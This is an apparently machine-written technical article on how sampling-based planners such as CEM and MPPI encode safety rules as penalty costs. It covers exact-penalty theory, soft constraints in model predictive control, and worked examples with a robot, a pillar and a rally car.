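# Guardrails as penalty costs in sampling-based planners

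## Planning by sampling, and how a safety rule becomes a cost

Sampling-based planning is a family of methods for choosing a machine's next action. The planner draws many candidate action sequences at random, uses a model to predict where each one leads, scores the predictions, and moves its plan toward the sequences that scored well. Engineers use such planners to drive cars at the limit of their tires' grip and to fly drones between obstacles. They usually build safety rules, or guardrails, into the score by adding an extra cost, the guardrail penalty, to any sequence that would break a rule. The penalty worsens that sequence's score, so the planner moves away from it.

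Costs of this kind also matter outside robotics because Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes using them to make AI systems safe. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, use the two standard sampling planners from robotics with a world model they trained on video.

### A robot, a pillar and a goal

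Suppose a small robot stands in a hall. Its goal is ten metres straight ahead, and a round pillar, one metre across, stands halfway there. The robot's state x is its position, and its action u is a velocity of at most 2 metres per second, held for a tenth of a second.

A world model is a function F that predicts the next state from the current state and an action: xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ). For this robot, F adds the velocity times a tenth of a second to the old position. A car sliding on dirt is harder to model. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) drove a one-fifth-scale rally car. They trained a neural network with 1,412 parameters on 30 minutes of human driving to learn the difficult part of F.

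Applying F repeatedly to one candidate action sequence gives a rollout, the series of states that the sequence should produce. The number of steps is the horizon. With a horizon of 30 steps, or three seconds, the robot can cover six metres, which takes it just past the pillar. The task cost measures how poorly a rollout performs the task; here it can be the remaining distance, summed over the 30 steps. Driving straight ahead at full speed has a task cost of 207, while a detour that clears the pillar by about ten centimetres has a task cost of about 208.

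The straight line is therefore the better plan according to F, even though it goes through the pillar, because F doesn't account for the pillar. The planner also needs a constraint, a condition that every state in the rollout must meet. Let h(x) be the clearance, the distance from the robot to the pillar's surface, counted as negative if the robot is inside the pillar. The constraint is h(x) ≥ 0 at every step, and a rollout that satisfies every constraint is feasible.

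The robot executes only the first of the 30 actions, measures where it has ended up, and plans another 30 steps from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control, and *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) traces its first use to the process industries. Because each plan starts from the measured state, a wheel slip or an error in F spoils one step instead of the whole journey. However, nothing beyond the horizon influences the plan. If the robot looked only one second ahead from its starting point, no rollout would reach the pillar, so a rule about pillars would have no effect.

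### The cross-entropy method

The older of the two planners, the cross-entropy method (CEM), began as a way to estimate very small probabilities. According to *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), Reuven Rubinstein, a co-author of the tutorial, published the method's forerunner in 1997 for rare events in random networks, and by 1999 had turned it into an optimisation method. The same procedure works for both uses because an excellent solution is a rare event under random guessing, so shifting a sampling distribution until rare events become common also shifts it toward excellent solutions.

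The tutorial's toy problem shows how quickly the method works. The task is to recover a hidden string of ten bits, and the only feedback on each guess is the number of bits that match. The method starts with a fair coin for each bit, makes 50 guesses a round, keeps the best five, and resets each coin's bias to the frequency of ones among those five. It recovers the string after three updates.

A planner does the same with action sequences in place of bit strings:

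1. Measure the current state, and start from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a spread for each step.
2. Sample K sequences from it.
3. Roll each one out through the world model and add up its cost.
4. Rank the sequences by cost and keep the best few, the elites.
5. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites, and repeat steps 2 to 5 a few times.
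6. Execute the first action of the mean sequence, shift the rest forward by one step, and return to step 1.

Step 5 causes trouble in a fast control loop because the spread shrinks quickly once the elites are similar, while a good plan can turn bad within a few time steps as the surroundings change. For their rally car, Williams and colleagues tried several ways of letting the spread grow again, but none worked in general, so they held it constant.

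### Model predictive path integral control

The second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), comes from Georgia Tech. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) describes the algorithm and tests it in simulation. The first paper on driving a real car with it was presented at a robotics conference in Stockholm in May 2016, as Ackerman reported in *Autonomous Mini Rally Car Teaches Itself to Powerslide* (2016). *Information Theoretic MPC for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the method to neural network world models. Williams, Drews and colleagues published the journal version of the long rally-car study, *Information-Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, in December 2018.

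MPPI keeps a single current plan (u₀, u₁, …) and improves it as follows:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Sample K sequences of Gaussian noise. Candidate k applies the action uₜ + εₖₜ at step t, where εₖₜ is its noise at that step.
3. Roll each candidate out through the world model and add up its cost Sₖ.
4. Give each candidate the weight wₖ = exp(−(Sₖ − Sₘᵢₙ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−(Sⱼ − Sₘᵢₙ)/λ), where Sₘᵢₙ is the lowest cost in the batch and λ is the temperature.
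5. Move the plan by the weighted average of the noise: uₜ ← uₜ + Σₖ wₖ εₖₜ.
6. Execute u₀, shift the rest of the plan forward by one step, and return to step 1.

Subtracting Sₘᵢₙ keeps the computer from rounding every weight to zero, and it leaves the weights unchanged because it cancels in the fraction. The weights depend on the temperature λ. The detour's cost is about 1.1 higher than the straight line's, so it gets about a third of the straight line's weight when λ = 1 and about one fifty-thousandth when λ = 0.1. As λ goes to zero, all the weight falls on the single lowest-cost rollout, and as λ grows, the update approaches a plain average of the whole batch.

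The exponential comes from an optimisation problem. Williams and colleagues start from a base distribution P over action sequences and seek the distribution Q that minimises E_Q[S] + λ·KL(Q‖P). The first term is the average cost under Q, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. The minimising distribution has density q*(V) = (1/η)·exp(−S(V)/λ)·p(V), where V is a whole action sequence, p is the density of P, and η is the constant that makes the total probability one. There is no direct way to sample from q*, but among Gaussians of a given spread, the one closest to q* has the same mean as q*. The weighted average in step 5 estimates that mean from samples around the current plan. Because those samples are not drawn from P, the estimate needs a correction, which enters the score Sₖ as a small penalty on control effort.

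The two planners differ mainly in how they turn scores into an update. CEM weights the elites equally and discards the other candidates, while MPPI uses every candidate, with a weight that decreases exponentially with its cost.

### Why engineers sample, and where constraints get lost

Neither planner needs derivatives, so the cost can include an indicator that jumps from 0 to 1 when a drone hits a tree. A planner that follows slopes gets nothing from such a term, because its slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump. Williams and colleagues ran into this problem in 2015 when they compared MPPI with differential dynamic programming on a simulated quadrotor flying through a forest of cylinders. MPPI's cost contained the term 1000·C, where C is 0 before a crash and 1 after. A crashed quadrotor stayed where it was for the rest of the rollout, so an early crash added more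 to the total cost than a late one. Differential dynamic programming approximates the cost with a quadratic function, which made the crash term useless, so they replaced it with a smooth term that repelled the quadrotor from every nearby obstacle. MPPI flew faster and passed closer to the cylinders, though some of that advantage may come from differences between the two cost functions, which the experimenters wrote separately.

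Derivatives of the world model can be a problem too. *The Trajectory Bundle Method* (Tracy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learned model may predict well and still have poor derivatives. The dynamics of robots that make and break contact with things are also awkward to differentiate.

Rollouts do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. At 40 plans a second, 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds each require 4.8 million evaluations of the world model every second, and the rally car did work on this scale with an onboard graphics card. Sampling needs this much computation partly because it does not use information about slopes. Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, note that where slopes exist, sampling solvers often need more computation than solvers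 that use them.

Neither CEM nor MPPI accepts constraints as a separate input. A conventional solver takes a cost to minimise and a list of conditions that the answer must satisfy, while these planners take only one number per rollout. Homburger and colleagues show that standard MPPI is restricted to a cost made up of an arbitrary function of the states and a quadratic function of the actions. Tracy and colleagues list its inability to handle constraints directly as one of its weaknesses. Homburger and colleagues also prove that MPPI's error in the planned actions shrinks with the square of the sampling spread, provided the temperature shrinks in step, but their proof assumes a smooth, unconstrained problem.

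Limits on actions are easy to enforce. If the motor cannot exceed 2 metres per second, the programmer clips each sampled action to that range before feeding it to F, so every rollout respects the limit. This works because the planner chooses the actions directly. But "stay out of the pillar" is a rule about states, which the planner controls only indirectly, through F, so clipping cannot enforce it.

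Throwing away every rollout that enters the pillar shrinks the batch, and it leaves nothing to average if the robot has skidded so close that every sample touches the pillar. Williams and colleagues make a related point about crash barriers. A car that has already hit a barrier still has to steer away from it, so the planner must be able to rank bad options against each other, even though avoiding the barrier looks like an absolute rule.

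### The penalised cost

The usual remedy is to fold the rule into the one number that the planner does take in:

S = task cost + ρ·v

Here v is the violation measure, which is zero for a rollout that obeys the constraint and positive otherwise. The penalty weight ρ is the amount that one unit of violation adds to the total, in units of task cost. The programmer adds one such term for each constraint and leaves the planner itself unchanged.

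In the hall, the straight rollout spends five steps inside the pillar, at depths of 10, 30, 50, 30 and 10 centimetres. If v is the sum of the depths in metres, then v = 1.3. The detour has v = 0 and a task cost about 1.1 higher, so its total cost is lower when ρ exceeds roughly 0.8. Below that weight, the robot's best plan is to hit the pillar. The threshold depends on the hall, the pillar and the task cost, and a programmer who doubled the task cost would have to double ρ as well to get the same behaviour.

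Designers choose how v grows with the depth of the violation separately from its weight. The table gives the penalty for a single step under four common shapes of v, with ρ = 100 and clearance h in metres.

| Shape | Charge for one step | 10 cm outside | 10 cm inside | 50 cm inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ρ if h < 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear (hinge) | ρ·max(0, −h) | 0 | 10 | 50 |
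| Quadratic | ρ·max(0, −h)² | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −ρ·log h if h > 0, otherwise ∞ | 230 | ∞ | ∞ |

A fixed penalty is the closest translation of a plain prohibition, but only a planner that doesn't rely on gradients can make much use of it. The penalty is the same for a graze and a head-on collision. When every rollout violates the rule at every step, all of them receive the same penalty, so it can't guide the planner back to safety.

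A linear penalty lowers the cost by the same amount for each centimetre the violation shrinks. Conventional solvers also use linear penalties, although they can handle constraints directly. Tracy and colleagues explain that many of these solvers replace the original problem with a series of simpler approximations, which may have no feasible solution even if the original has one. Turning the constraint into a linear penalty guarantees that a solution always exists.

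A quadratic penalty is smooth at the boundary, which helps gradient-based solvers, but it penalizes small violations very little. With ρ = 100, cutting into the pillar by one centimetre adds 0.01 per step under the quadratic penalty and 1 under the linear one. This difference determines whether a finite weight can give exactly the same behaviour as a hard constraint.

The logarithmic barrier is the odd one out. It is not a violation measure in the strict sense, since it charges a robot that is still obeying the rule, and charges more the closer the robot comes to the boundary. Its weight also works the other way round. Raising ρ makes the first three penalties stricter at the boundary; with the barrier, a smaller ρ lets the robot come closer before the charge becomes noticeable, while the wall at the boundary stays infinitely high. A robot that finds itself on the wrong side faces an infinite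 cost on every rollout that starts there, and the planner can no longer rank them. (A control barrier function, despite the name, is something else: it limits how fast the clearance may shrink.)

Whatever the penalty's shape, the planner weighs it against the task cost in a single sum. Coker and Cui observe that penalising violations encourages safe behaviour but does not by itself guarantee it. They add that the planner may use much of its computation on unsafe rollouts that contribute little to the update.

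### The crash charge of the rally car

Williams and colleagues gave their rally car a cost with three separately weighted parts, for position on the track, speed, and stability. The speed part is the squared difference from a target speed. The other two each combine a term that rises gradually with a fixed penalty.

The position cost uses a map whose value is 0 in the middle of the track and 1 at either edge. The planner adds this value to a rollout's cost at every step, and wherever the value exceeds 0.99 it adds a penalty of 10,000 × 0.9ᵗ, where t counts steps into the future. With 40 steps a second and a two-second horizon, the penalty for being off the track is 9,000 at the next step, about 150 one second ahead, and about 2 at the end of the horizon. A penalty without this decay worked in simulation, where the world model was perfect, but failed on the real car. A hard enough bump could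 throw the whole set of rollouts off the track, so that nearly all of them incurred the full penalty and the optimisation became unstable.

The stability term penalizes the square of the slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it is moving. It adds another 10,000, with no decay, when that angle exceeds 0.75 radians (about 43 degrees). The term is meant to prevent spins and rollovers.

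With the neural-network model and a target speed of 11 metres per second, well beyond what the track's grip allowed, MPPI completed all its counted laps counter-clockwise but 76 per cent clockwise, with the same cost function. Williams and colleagues attributed the clockwise failures to the model, which predicted that the car would turn more sharply than it did. On those laps, the planner therefore applied the penalty to a different path from the one the car took.

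## When a finite penalty equals a hard constraint

In the hall, a weight of roughly 0.8 gave the detour a lower penalised cost than the straight line through the pillar, but that comparison involved only two rollouts. A planner searching every possible action sequence might still find a third, with a lower penalised cost than the detour, that clips the pillar's edge. Some finite weight may rule this out, so that minimising the penalised cost gives the same plan as minimising the task cost subject to the constraint. Mathematicians then call the penalty exact. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

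The theory assumes a perfect optimiser, but CEM and MPPI work from a finite batch of samples, and MPPI also averages over them at a positive temperature. At best, then, their penalty guardrails work as well as hard constraints.

### One variable and one limit

Suppose we want to choose a number x to minimise (x − a)² subject to x ≤ 1, and consider a = 2 first. Without the constraint, the minimum is 0, at x = 2. The constraint raises the minimum to 1, at x = 1.

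If a linear penalty replaces the limit, the total cost becomes (x − 2)² + ρ·max(0, x − 1). Above the limit, the slope is 2(x − 2) + ρ, so the minimum is at x = 2 − ρ/2 as long as that value exceeds 1. A weight of ρ = 1 gives x = 1.5, and ρ = 1.9 gives x = 1.05. For every ρ ≥ 2, the minimum is at exactly x = 1.

With a quadratic penalty, ρ·max(0, x − 1)², the minimum is instead at x = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ). The violation is a third at ρ = 2, a tenth at ρ = 9 and a hundredth at ρ = 99, and it never reaches zero for any finite ρ. Just above x = 1, the task cost falls at a rate of 2 per unit of x. The linear penalty rises at a constant rate of ρ, but the quadratic penalty rises at a rate of 2ρ(x − 1), which is zero at the boundary. A small enough violation therefore always lowers the total cost.

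A fixed penalty enforces the constraint when it exceeds the total reduction in task cost from violating it, regardless of the rate of reduction. Every x above 1 incurs the same penalty ρ, so the best violation is x = 2, where the task cost is 0. At x = 1 the task cost is 1, so the fixed penalty enforces the constraint for any ρ above 1.

The same ratio determines the threshold for ρ in all three cases. Let f be the task cost, f* the lowest task cost that the constraint allows, and v the violation measure. The penalised cost of an infeasible x is at least f* whenever ρ·v(x) ≥ f* − f(x), so the threshold is the largest value of (f* − f(x))/v(x), the saving per unit of violation, over all infeasible x. For the linear penalty the ratio is 3 − x, which approaches 2 at the boundary. For the quadratic penalty it is (3 − x)/(x − 1), which has no upper bound. In the hall, the weight of 0.8 was this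 ratio for one rollout, the straight line. A rollout that only clips the pillar spends fewer steps inside it and can save more task cost per centimetre of depth, so the true threshold can be higher.

The threshold also depends on how much the task rewards crossing the limit. For any a above 1, the linear penalty needs a weight of at least 2(a − 1), and the fixed penalty needs more than (a − 1)². Any weight chosen in advance will therefore be too small if a is large enough. With ρ = 100, the fixed penalty fails once a exceeds 11, and the linear one fails once a exceeds 51.

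| Penalty | Weight needed when a = 2 | Weight needed for any a > 1 | Violation when ρ = 100 and a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | above 1 | above (a − 1)² | 59 |
| Linear | 2 | 2(a − 1) | 9 |
| Quadratic | no finite weight | no finite weight | about 0.58 |

The quadratic penalty does better in the last column. It always allows a small violation, but it gets steeper as the violation grows, so a very strong incentive causes a much smaller violation than it does under a linear penalty of the same weight. Designers can also add the two penalties together. With both weights at 100, the violation at a = 60 drops to about 0.09, although the linear weight must still reach 2(a − 1) to eliminate it.

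### The theorem

The number 2 in the example is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable task cost would fall if the designer loosened the constraint slightly. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best cost from 1 to 0.9801, a fall of about 2 per unit, and the rate approaches exactly 2 as the change gets smaller.

*Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) gives the general result for convex problems. The original problem is to minimise f(z) subject to constraints gⱼ(z) ≤ 0, where f and every gⱼ are convex functions and z ranges over a closed convex set. The theorem assumes that an optimal solution exists, that the problem has finite multipliers μⱼ ≥ 0, and that strong duality holds, meaning that replacing the constraints with terms μⱼgⱼ(z) added to f(z) leaves the optimal value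 unchanged. The penalised problem drops the constraints and adds ρ times the sum of their violations to f(z).

- If ρ is at least as large as the largest multiplier, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.
- If ρ is strictly larger, the two problems also have exactly the same solutions.

When the task cost is linear, it matters whether the penalty weight ρ equals the constraint's multiplier or exceeds it. Minimising −x subject to x ≤ 1 has a multiplier of 1, and with ρ = 1 the penalised cost is −1 at every x ≥ 1. The optimal value is correct, but a planner could return x = 500. Any weight above 1 makes x = 1 the only minimiser.

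The proof takes only a few lines. Strong duality means that f(z) + Σ μⱼgⱼ(z) ≥ f* for every z. Each gⱼ(z) is at most vⱼ(z) = max(0, gⱼ(z)), the violation of that constraint, so f(z) ≥ f* − Σ μⱼvⱼ(z). Adding the penalty to both sides gives

f(z) + ρ·Σ vⱼ(z) ≥ f* + Σ (ρ − μⱼ)·vⱼ(z).

When ρ is at least as large as every μⱼ, the last sum cannot be negative, so no violation brings the cost below f*. When ρ is strictly larger than every μⱼ, any violation raises the cost above f*.

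The threshold depends on how the designer combines the violations. Suppose two constraints have multipliers 3 and 4. A penalty on the sum of the violations needs a weight of 4, the larger multiplier. A penalty on the worst violation needs 7, the sum of the multipliers, because violating the second constraint as much as the first adds nothing to the penalty. A penalty on the square root of the summed squares needs 5. In general, the weight must be at least the size of the multiplier vector, measured in the dual of the norm used to combine the violations.

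The proof uses convexity only to obtain its first inequality. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), which applies hinge penalties to the fine-tuning of language models, assumes that inequality and gives each constraint its own weight. Each weight then has to exceed only the multiplier of its own constraint. This is useful when obeying one rule worsens the objective far more than obeying the others, because the designer can give that rule a large weight without raising the rest.

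### What can go wrong with the multiplier

A finite multiplier does not always exist, even in a convex problem. Suppose a programmer rewrites the limit x ≤ 1 as max(0, x − 1)² ≤ 0, which allows exactly the same values of x. Loosening the right-hand side from 0 to 0.0001 lets x rise to 1.01 and reduces the objective by 0.0199, a rate of 199 per unit of loosening. This rate grows without bound as the loosening shrinks toward zero. A linear penalty on the rewritten constraint is a quadratic penalty on the original one, so no finite weight makes the quadratic penalty exact in this example.

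Constraint qualifications are conditions that exclude such cases. The best known one for convex problems, Slater's condition, requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. The point x = 0 does this for x − 1 ≤ 0, but no point does it for (x − 1)² ≤ 0, because a square is never negative.

Not all authors use "exact" this strictly. *A Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Perspective on Gradient-Based Optimization* (2026) uses "exact penalties" for a heavily weighted sum of squared violations, which in general only approximates the constraint.

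### Local and global exactness

The pillar makes the robot's problem non-convex, because the plan halfway between one that passes on the left and one that passes on the right goes straight through the pillar. Without convexity, a weight above the multiplier may ensure only that small changes to the constrained solution don't improve it.

Suppose the objective is to minimise −x³ subject to x ≤ 1. The best allowed point is x = 1, where the multiplier is 3. With a penalty weight of ρ = 5, the penalised cost rises on both sides of x = 1, so a planner that searches only nearby stays there. But the objective falls by x² + x + 1 per unit of violation, which grows with x, and every point beyond about x = 1.56 has a lower penalised cost than x = 1. If x can grow without limit, no finite weight prevents this. If the machine's physical range ends at x = 3, the reduction per unit of violation peaks at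 13, so any weight above 13, more than four times the multiplier, keeps the minimum at x = 1.

In *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II*, Dolgopolik (2020) distinguishes three degrees of exactness. A penalty is locally exact at a solution of the constrained problem if that solution is still a local minimum of the penalised cost for every large enough ρ. It is globally exact if the two problems have the same set of best solutions for every large enough ρ. It is completely exact if their local minima and stationary points match as well. Dolgopolik wants complete exactness because optimisation methods often find only local minima or stationary points. A globally exact penalty can still leave a local minimum inside a forbidden region, where a numerical method may stop.

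A penalty with a large enough weight is locally exact if two conditions hold near the solution. The task cost must change by at most L per unit of distance, and the violation measure must grow by at least c > 0 per unit of distance from the feasible set. Leaving the feasible set then reduces the task cost by at most L/c per unit of violation, so a weight of L/c is enough. The quadratic penalty fails the second condition because its violation measure has zero slope at the boundary of the feasible set. *A Unified Regularity Condition for Optimal Control* (2026) also includes a bound on how fast the cost changes just outside the feasible set among its sufficient conditions.

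### When the rules conflict

If the one-variable example has a second rule, x ≥ 1.5, and a is still 2, no x satisfies both rules, so a solver with hard constraints has no solution. A penalised planner always returns a value of x, and the weights determine which value it returns.

If the rule x ≤ 1 has a weight of 10 and the rule x ≥ 1.5 has a weight of 5, then raising x between 1 and 1.5 adds 10 per unit to the first penalty, removes 5 per unit from the second, and lowers the task cost by at most 2 per unit. The minimum is therefore at x = 1, which satisfies the first rule and breaks the second by 0.5. Swapping the weights moves the minimum to x = 1.5. If both weights are 10, the total penalty is constant between the two limits, so the task cost determines the minimum, which is x = 1.5.

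Quadratic penalties produce a compromise. With weights of 10 and 5, the minimum is at about x = 1.22, which breaks both rules. Whether that is better depends on the rules. A compromise makes sense for two comfort limits on a room's temperature, but not for a robot that has to hit either a person or a wall.

The weights of linear penalties also add up across rules. If three rules each require x ≥ 1.5 with a weight of 5, their combined weight of 15 exceeds the single rule's weight of 10, and x moves to 1.5. A designer who wants one rule to always take priority needs a strict priority order, which planners can apply when ranking samples.

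*Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* studies quadratic problems in which some constraints depend on a changing parameter, such as the current state. As a single weight common to all the penalties grows to infinity, the penalised solution is optimal wherever the constraints can all be satisfied and minimises the sum of the violations wherever they cannot.

### Soft constraints in model predictive control

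Such conflicts are the main reason engineers use penalties in model predictive control even when their solver accepts hard constraints. A gust or a modelling error can push the machine into a state from which no allowed action sequence satisfies every limit. The solver then reports failure even though the machine urgently needs an action.

The standard remedy gives each constraint a slack variable. The limit x ≤ 1 becomes x ≤ 1 + ε with ε ≥ 0, and the controller adds a penalty of ρ·ε to the objective it minimizes. The smallest ε that satisfies the relaxed limit is max(0, x − 1), so the slack form is equivalent to the linear penalty. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied exact-penalty theory to these slacks. If the penalty is linear and its finite weight exceeds the dual norm of the multipliers, the softened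 controller returns the same plan as the hard-constrained one whenever the hard constraints can be satisfied.

The weight is hard to choose because a controller solves a new problem at every step, and each problem has its own multipliers. In the one-variable example, suppose x is the next position of a cart on a line, s is its current position, and u is the push, so that x = s + u. If the task cost is the effort u², it equals (x − s)², so s replaces a. The weight needed to keep x ≤ 1 is then 2(s − 1), which is 0.4 when s = 1.2 and 2 when s = 2.

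Suppose also that the push cannot exceed 1 in either direction. From any position up to 2, the cart can get back to the limit in one step, and a penalty weight of 2 is enough to give the same result as the hard constraint. From 2.5 it can't get back in one step, so the hard-constrained controller has no solution. The softened controller with ρ = 2 applies the full push and ends at 1.5, as close to the limit as possible.

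For the cart, the worst case is easy to find. Jerez and colleagues point out that, in general, the weight ρ must exceed the largest multiplier of any softened constraint over all feasible starting states. Designers rarely know this number in advance, so they treat ρ as a tuning parameter. Some methods adjust it while the controller runs.

Choosing a very large weight can also cause problems. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* notes that exactness may be lost if the linear term is too small, and gives an example in which a large one does harm. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, faced the same trade-off on a Siemens industrial controller connected to a simulated chemical reactor. They softened every limit except the one on the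 first action, which the actuator imposes physically. If the weight on violations is too small, the controller can break limits that it could have kept. A large weight can make the solver take more iterations when the limits are incompatible, and a slow industrial processor has time for only a few. They propose choosing the weight by running many simulated trials of several candidate controllers and bounding the probability that a new run would do worse.

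Hard and soft constraints can differ only in the penalty weight, ρ. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (2026) compares "hard" and "soft" temperature limits in building control, and its predictive controller uses the same penalised problem for both. The soft version uses ρ to weigh discomfort against the other costs, while the hard version sets ρ above the exact-penalty threshold.

The thresholds are also useful in inverse optimal control, where an engineer tries to recover an expert's task cost from the expert's actions. Conventional methods require identifying when a constraint limited the expert, but with noisy measurements the recorded path almost never lies exactly on a limit, so taken literally, the data imply that no constraint mattered. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, replace the constraints with linear penalties and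 estimate the penalty weights along with the task cost. They prove that this gives the same task cost as the conventional method when demonstrations are perfect. In simulations of three systems with noisy demonstrations, their method outperformed the usual relaxations.

In *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) use the penalty to train a neural network that approximates the best achievable cost from each state. The controller can then compare next states instead of solving the whole problem online. Classical model predictive control leaves the constraints out of this cost, so a controller that only minimises it can break them. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues therefore add linear slack penalties and tighten the limits slightly, so that the cost rises before the machine reaches the real boundary.

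That margin addresses violations the model fails to predict, which exactness does not cover. The theorem compares two optimisation problems that use the same world model, so these violations incur no penalty in either. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), which penalises excess product concentration in a chemical process, states that soft constraints on the predictions do not guarantee that the disturbed plant will obey them. As on the rally car's clockwise laps, no choice of ρ corrects a wrong prediction.

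### Limits that hold at every moment

The examples so far have had a handful of constraints, but "stay out of the pillar" applies at every moment of the trajectory, which in continuous time means infinitely many constraints. Dolgopolik works out when penalties are still exact in this setting.

His strongest result covers linear systems with convex constraints on the state. If the penalty is based on the worst violation over the whole trajectory, and some allowed trajectory stays strictly inside the limits throughout, a finite weight makes the penalised problem equivalent to the original under mild conditions on the cost function. For nonlinear systems, he proves local exactness under a constraint qualification, which roughly requires that some small change to the controls would move the trajectory inward at every moment it touches a limit. He also gives conditions for complete exactness in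 the nonlinear case, but does not expect to find versions that an engineer could easily check.

Two of his counterexamples show how exactness fails. In the first, a point moves along a line with velocity u between −1 and 1, and the task cost is −∫u² dt, which rewards speed in either direction. The constraint requires the point to stay at position 0 for the whole time T, at a cost of 0. If the point instead jitters between full speed forward and full speed backward, its task cost is −T however fast it switches, and switching faster keeps it as close to 0 as one likes. With T = 1 and a weight of 1,000 on the worst violation, 501 back-and-forth cycles are enough to give jittering a lower total cost than standing still, and faster switching has the same effect for any larger weight.

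A planner with fixed time steps cannot switch arbitrarily fast, which restores a finite threshold. If the planner divides the time into N steps, jittering gains T and strays by T/N, so the weight ρ must be at least N. A designer who shortens the time step to get more accurate predictions would therefore have to raise ρ too. Task costs that reward speed for its own sake are unusual, but a programmer who wants a robot to keep moving could write one by accident.

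The second counterexample replaces the fixed position with a one-sided limit, x ≤ 0, and starts the point exactly on that limit. A short burst of very fast motion gets the full reward while crossing the limit by a tiny amount, and again no finite weight prevents it. Slater's condition fails here because a trajectory that starts on the boundary cannot be strictly inside it throughout. The same can happen in a receding-horizon planner when the robot skims along an obstacle, since each new plan starts from the current position. Dolgopolik gives another example that starts on the boundary and so also fails the condition, but its penalty is exact because the task cost depends only on the states and not directly on the controls. *Exact Penalizations for Optimal Control Problems* (2025) has since given a systematic procedure for turning two classes of state-constrained problems into equivalent penalised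 ones.

How the penalty combines violations over time also matters. Planners usually add them up step by step, as in the hall, whereas Dolgopolik's main results use the single worst violation. A sum barely penalizes a deep violation that lasts only an instant. If a trajectory touches an obstacle at one moment, the multiplier can be concentrated at that moment. Halving the time step then roughly doubles the weight that a summed penalty needs, so no finite weight is enough in the continuous limit. A penalty on the worst violation avoids this problem because it depends on depth, not duration, but it does not fall when a planner shortens a violation without making it shallower.

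## How a penalty acts inside MPPI

With an exact penalty, a perfect optimiser would satisfy the constraint. MPPI instead returns a weighted average of its samples, so a guardrail penalty influences the robot only by changing the weights in that average. The averaged plan can differ from every sample.

### The discount on violating samples

MPPI weights a sample with total cost S in proportion to exp(−S/λ). *DM-MPPI* (2025) writes the total as a goal cost, a control cost and ρ times a violation cost. With a sum like this, the exponential splits into two factors:

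exp(−S/λ) = exp(−task cost/λ) · exp(−ρv/λ)

The first factor is the weight the sample would have had without a guardrail. The second is a discount, which equals 1 for a sample that obeys the rule and is smaller for one that breaks it. The discount never reaches zero, so MPPI never removes a violating sample outright. The discount depends on the penalty weight ρ only through ρ/λ. A fixed penalty of 10 multiplies a sample's weight by 0.000045 when λ = 1, but by 0.14 when λ = 5.

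A penalty's effect also depends on how many samples violate the rule. Suppose 950 of 1,000 samples violate it, and each has a task cost 2 units lower than a safe sample's but incurs a fixed penalty ρ.

| ρ | λ | Discount on each violating sample | Violators' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | 49% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000045 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.14 | 79% |

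At ρ = 2 the penalty cancels the saving, so all samples have equal weight and the violating samples, which make up 95 per cent of the batch, have 95 per cent of the weight. A perfect optimiser would obey the rule at any penalty above 2, but at ρ = 5 MPPI still gives almost half the weight in its plan to samples that break it. The top and bottom rows have the same discount but different shares because a higher temperature also reduces the advantage violating samples gain from their saving.

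To keep the violators' share below some fraction s, the designer needs

ρ > saving + λ·[ln(violators/safe samples) + ln((1 − s)/s)].

Keeping the share below 1 per cent in this batch requires ρ > 2 + 7.5λ, which is about 2.8 at λ = 0.1, 9.5 at λ = 1 and 40 at λ = 5. The 2 is the saving, which the penalty would have to exceed even with a perfect optimiser. The 7.5λ is needed because MPPI averages over samples, and it disappears as λ goes to zero.

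The share of the weight that violators can hold without causing a collision depends on the geometry. Suppose the safe samples all pass 60 centimetres to the left of the centre of the pillar in the hall, while the violators on average go straight through its centre. The pillar's radius is 50 centimetres. The robot's position is a sum of its velocities, so averaging the actions averages the paths. With λ = 1 and ρ = 10, the averaged path passes almost 60 centimetres from the centre and clears the pillar. With ρ = 5, it passes 31 centimetres from the centre and hits the pillar. The averaged path clears the pillar only if the violators hold less than a sixth of the weight, which requires ρ to be at least about 6.6.

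Engineers often choose a much larger ratio. *OA-MPPI* (Palladino, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flies a drone with λ = 0.1 and a penalty of 50 for every step at which a rollout hits a mapped obstacle. One such step multiplies the rollout's weight by e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. That would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the penalty effectively removes the rollout as long as some other rollout is free of collisions.

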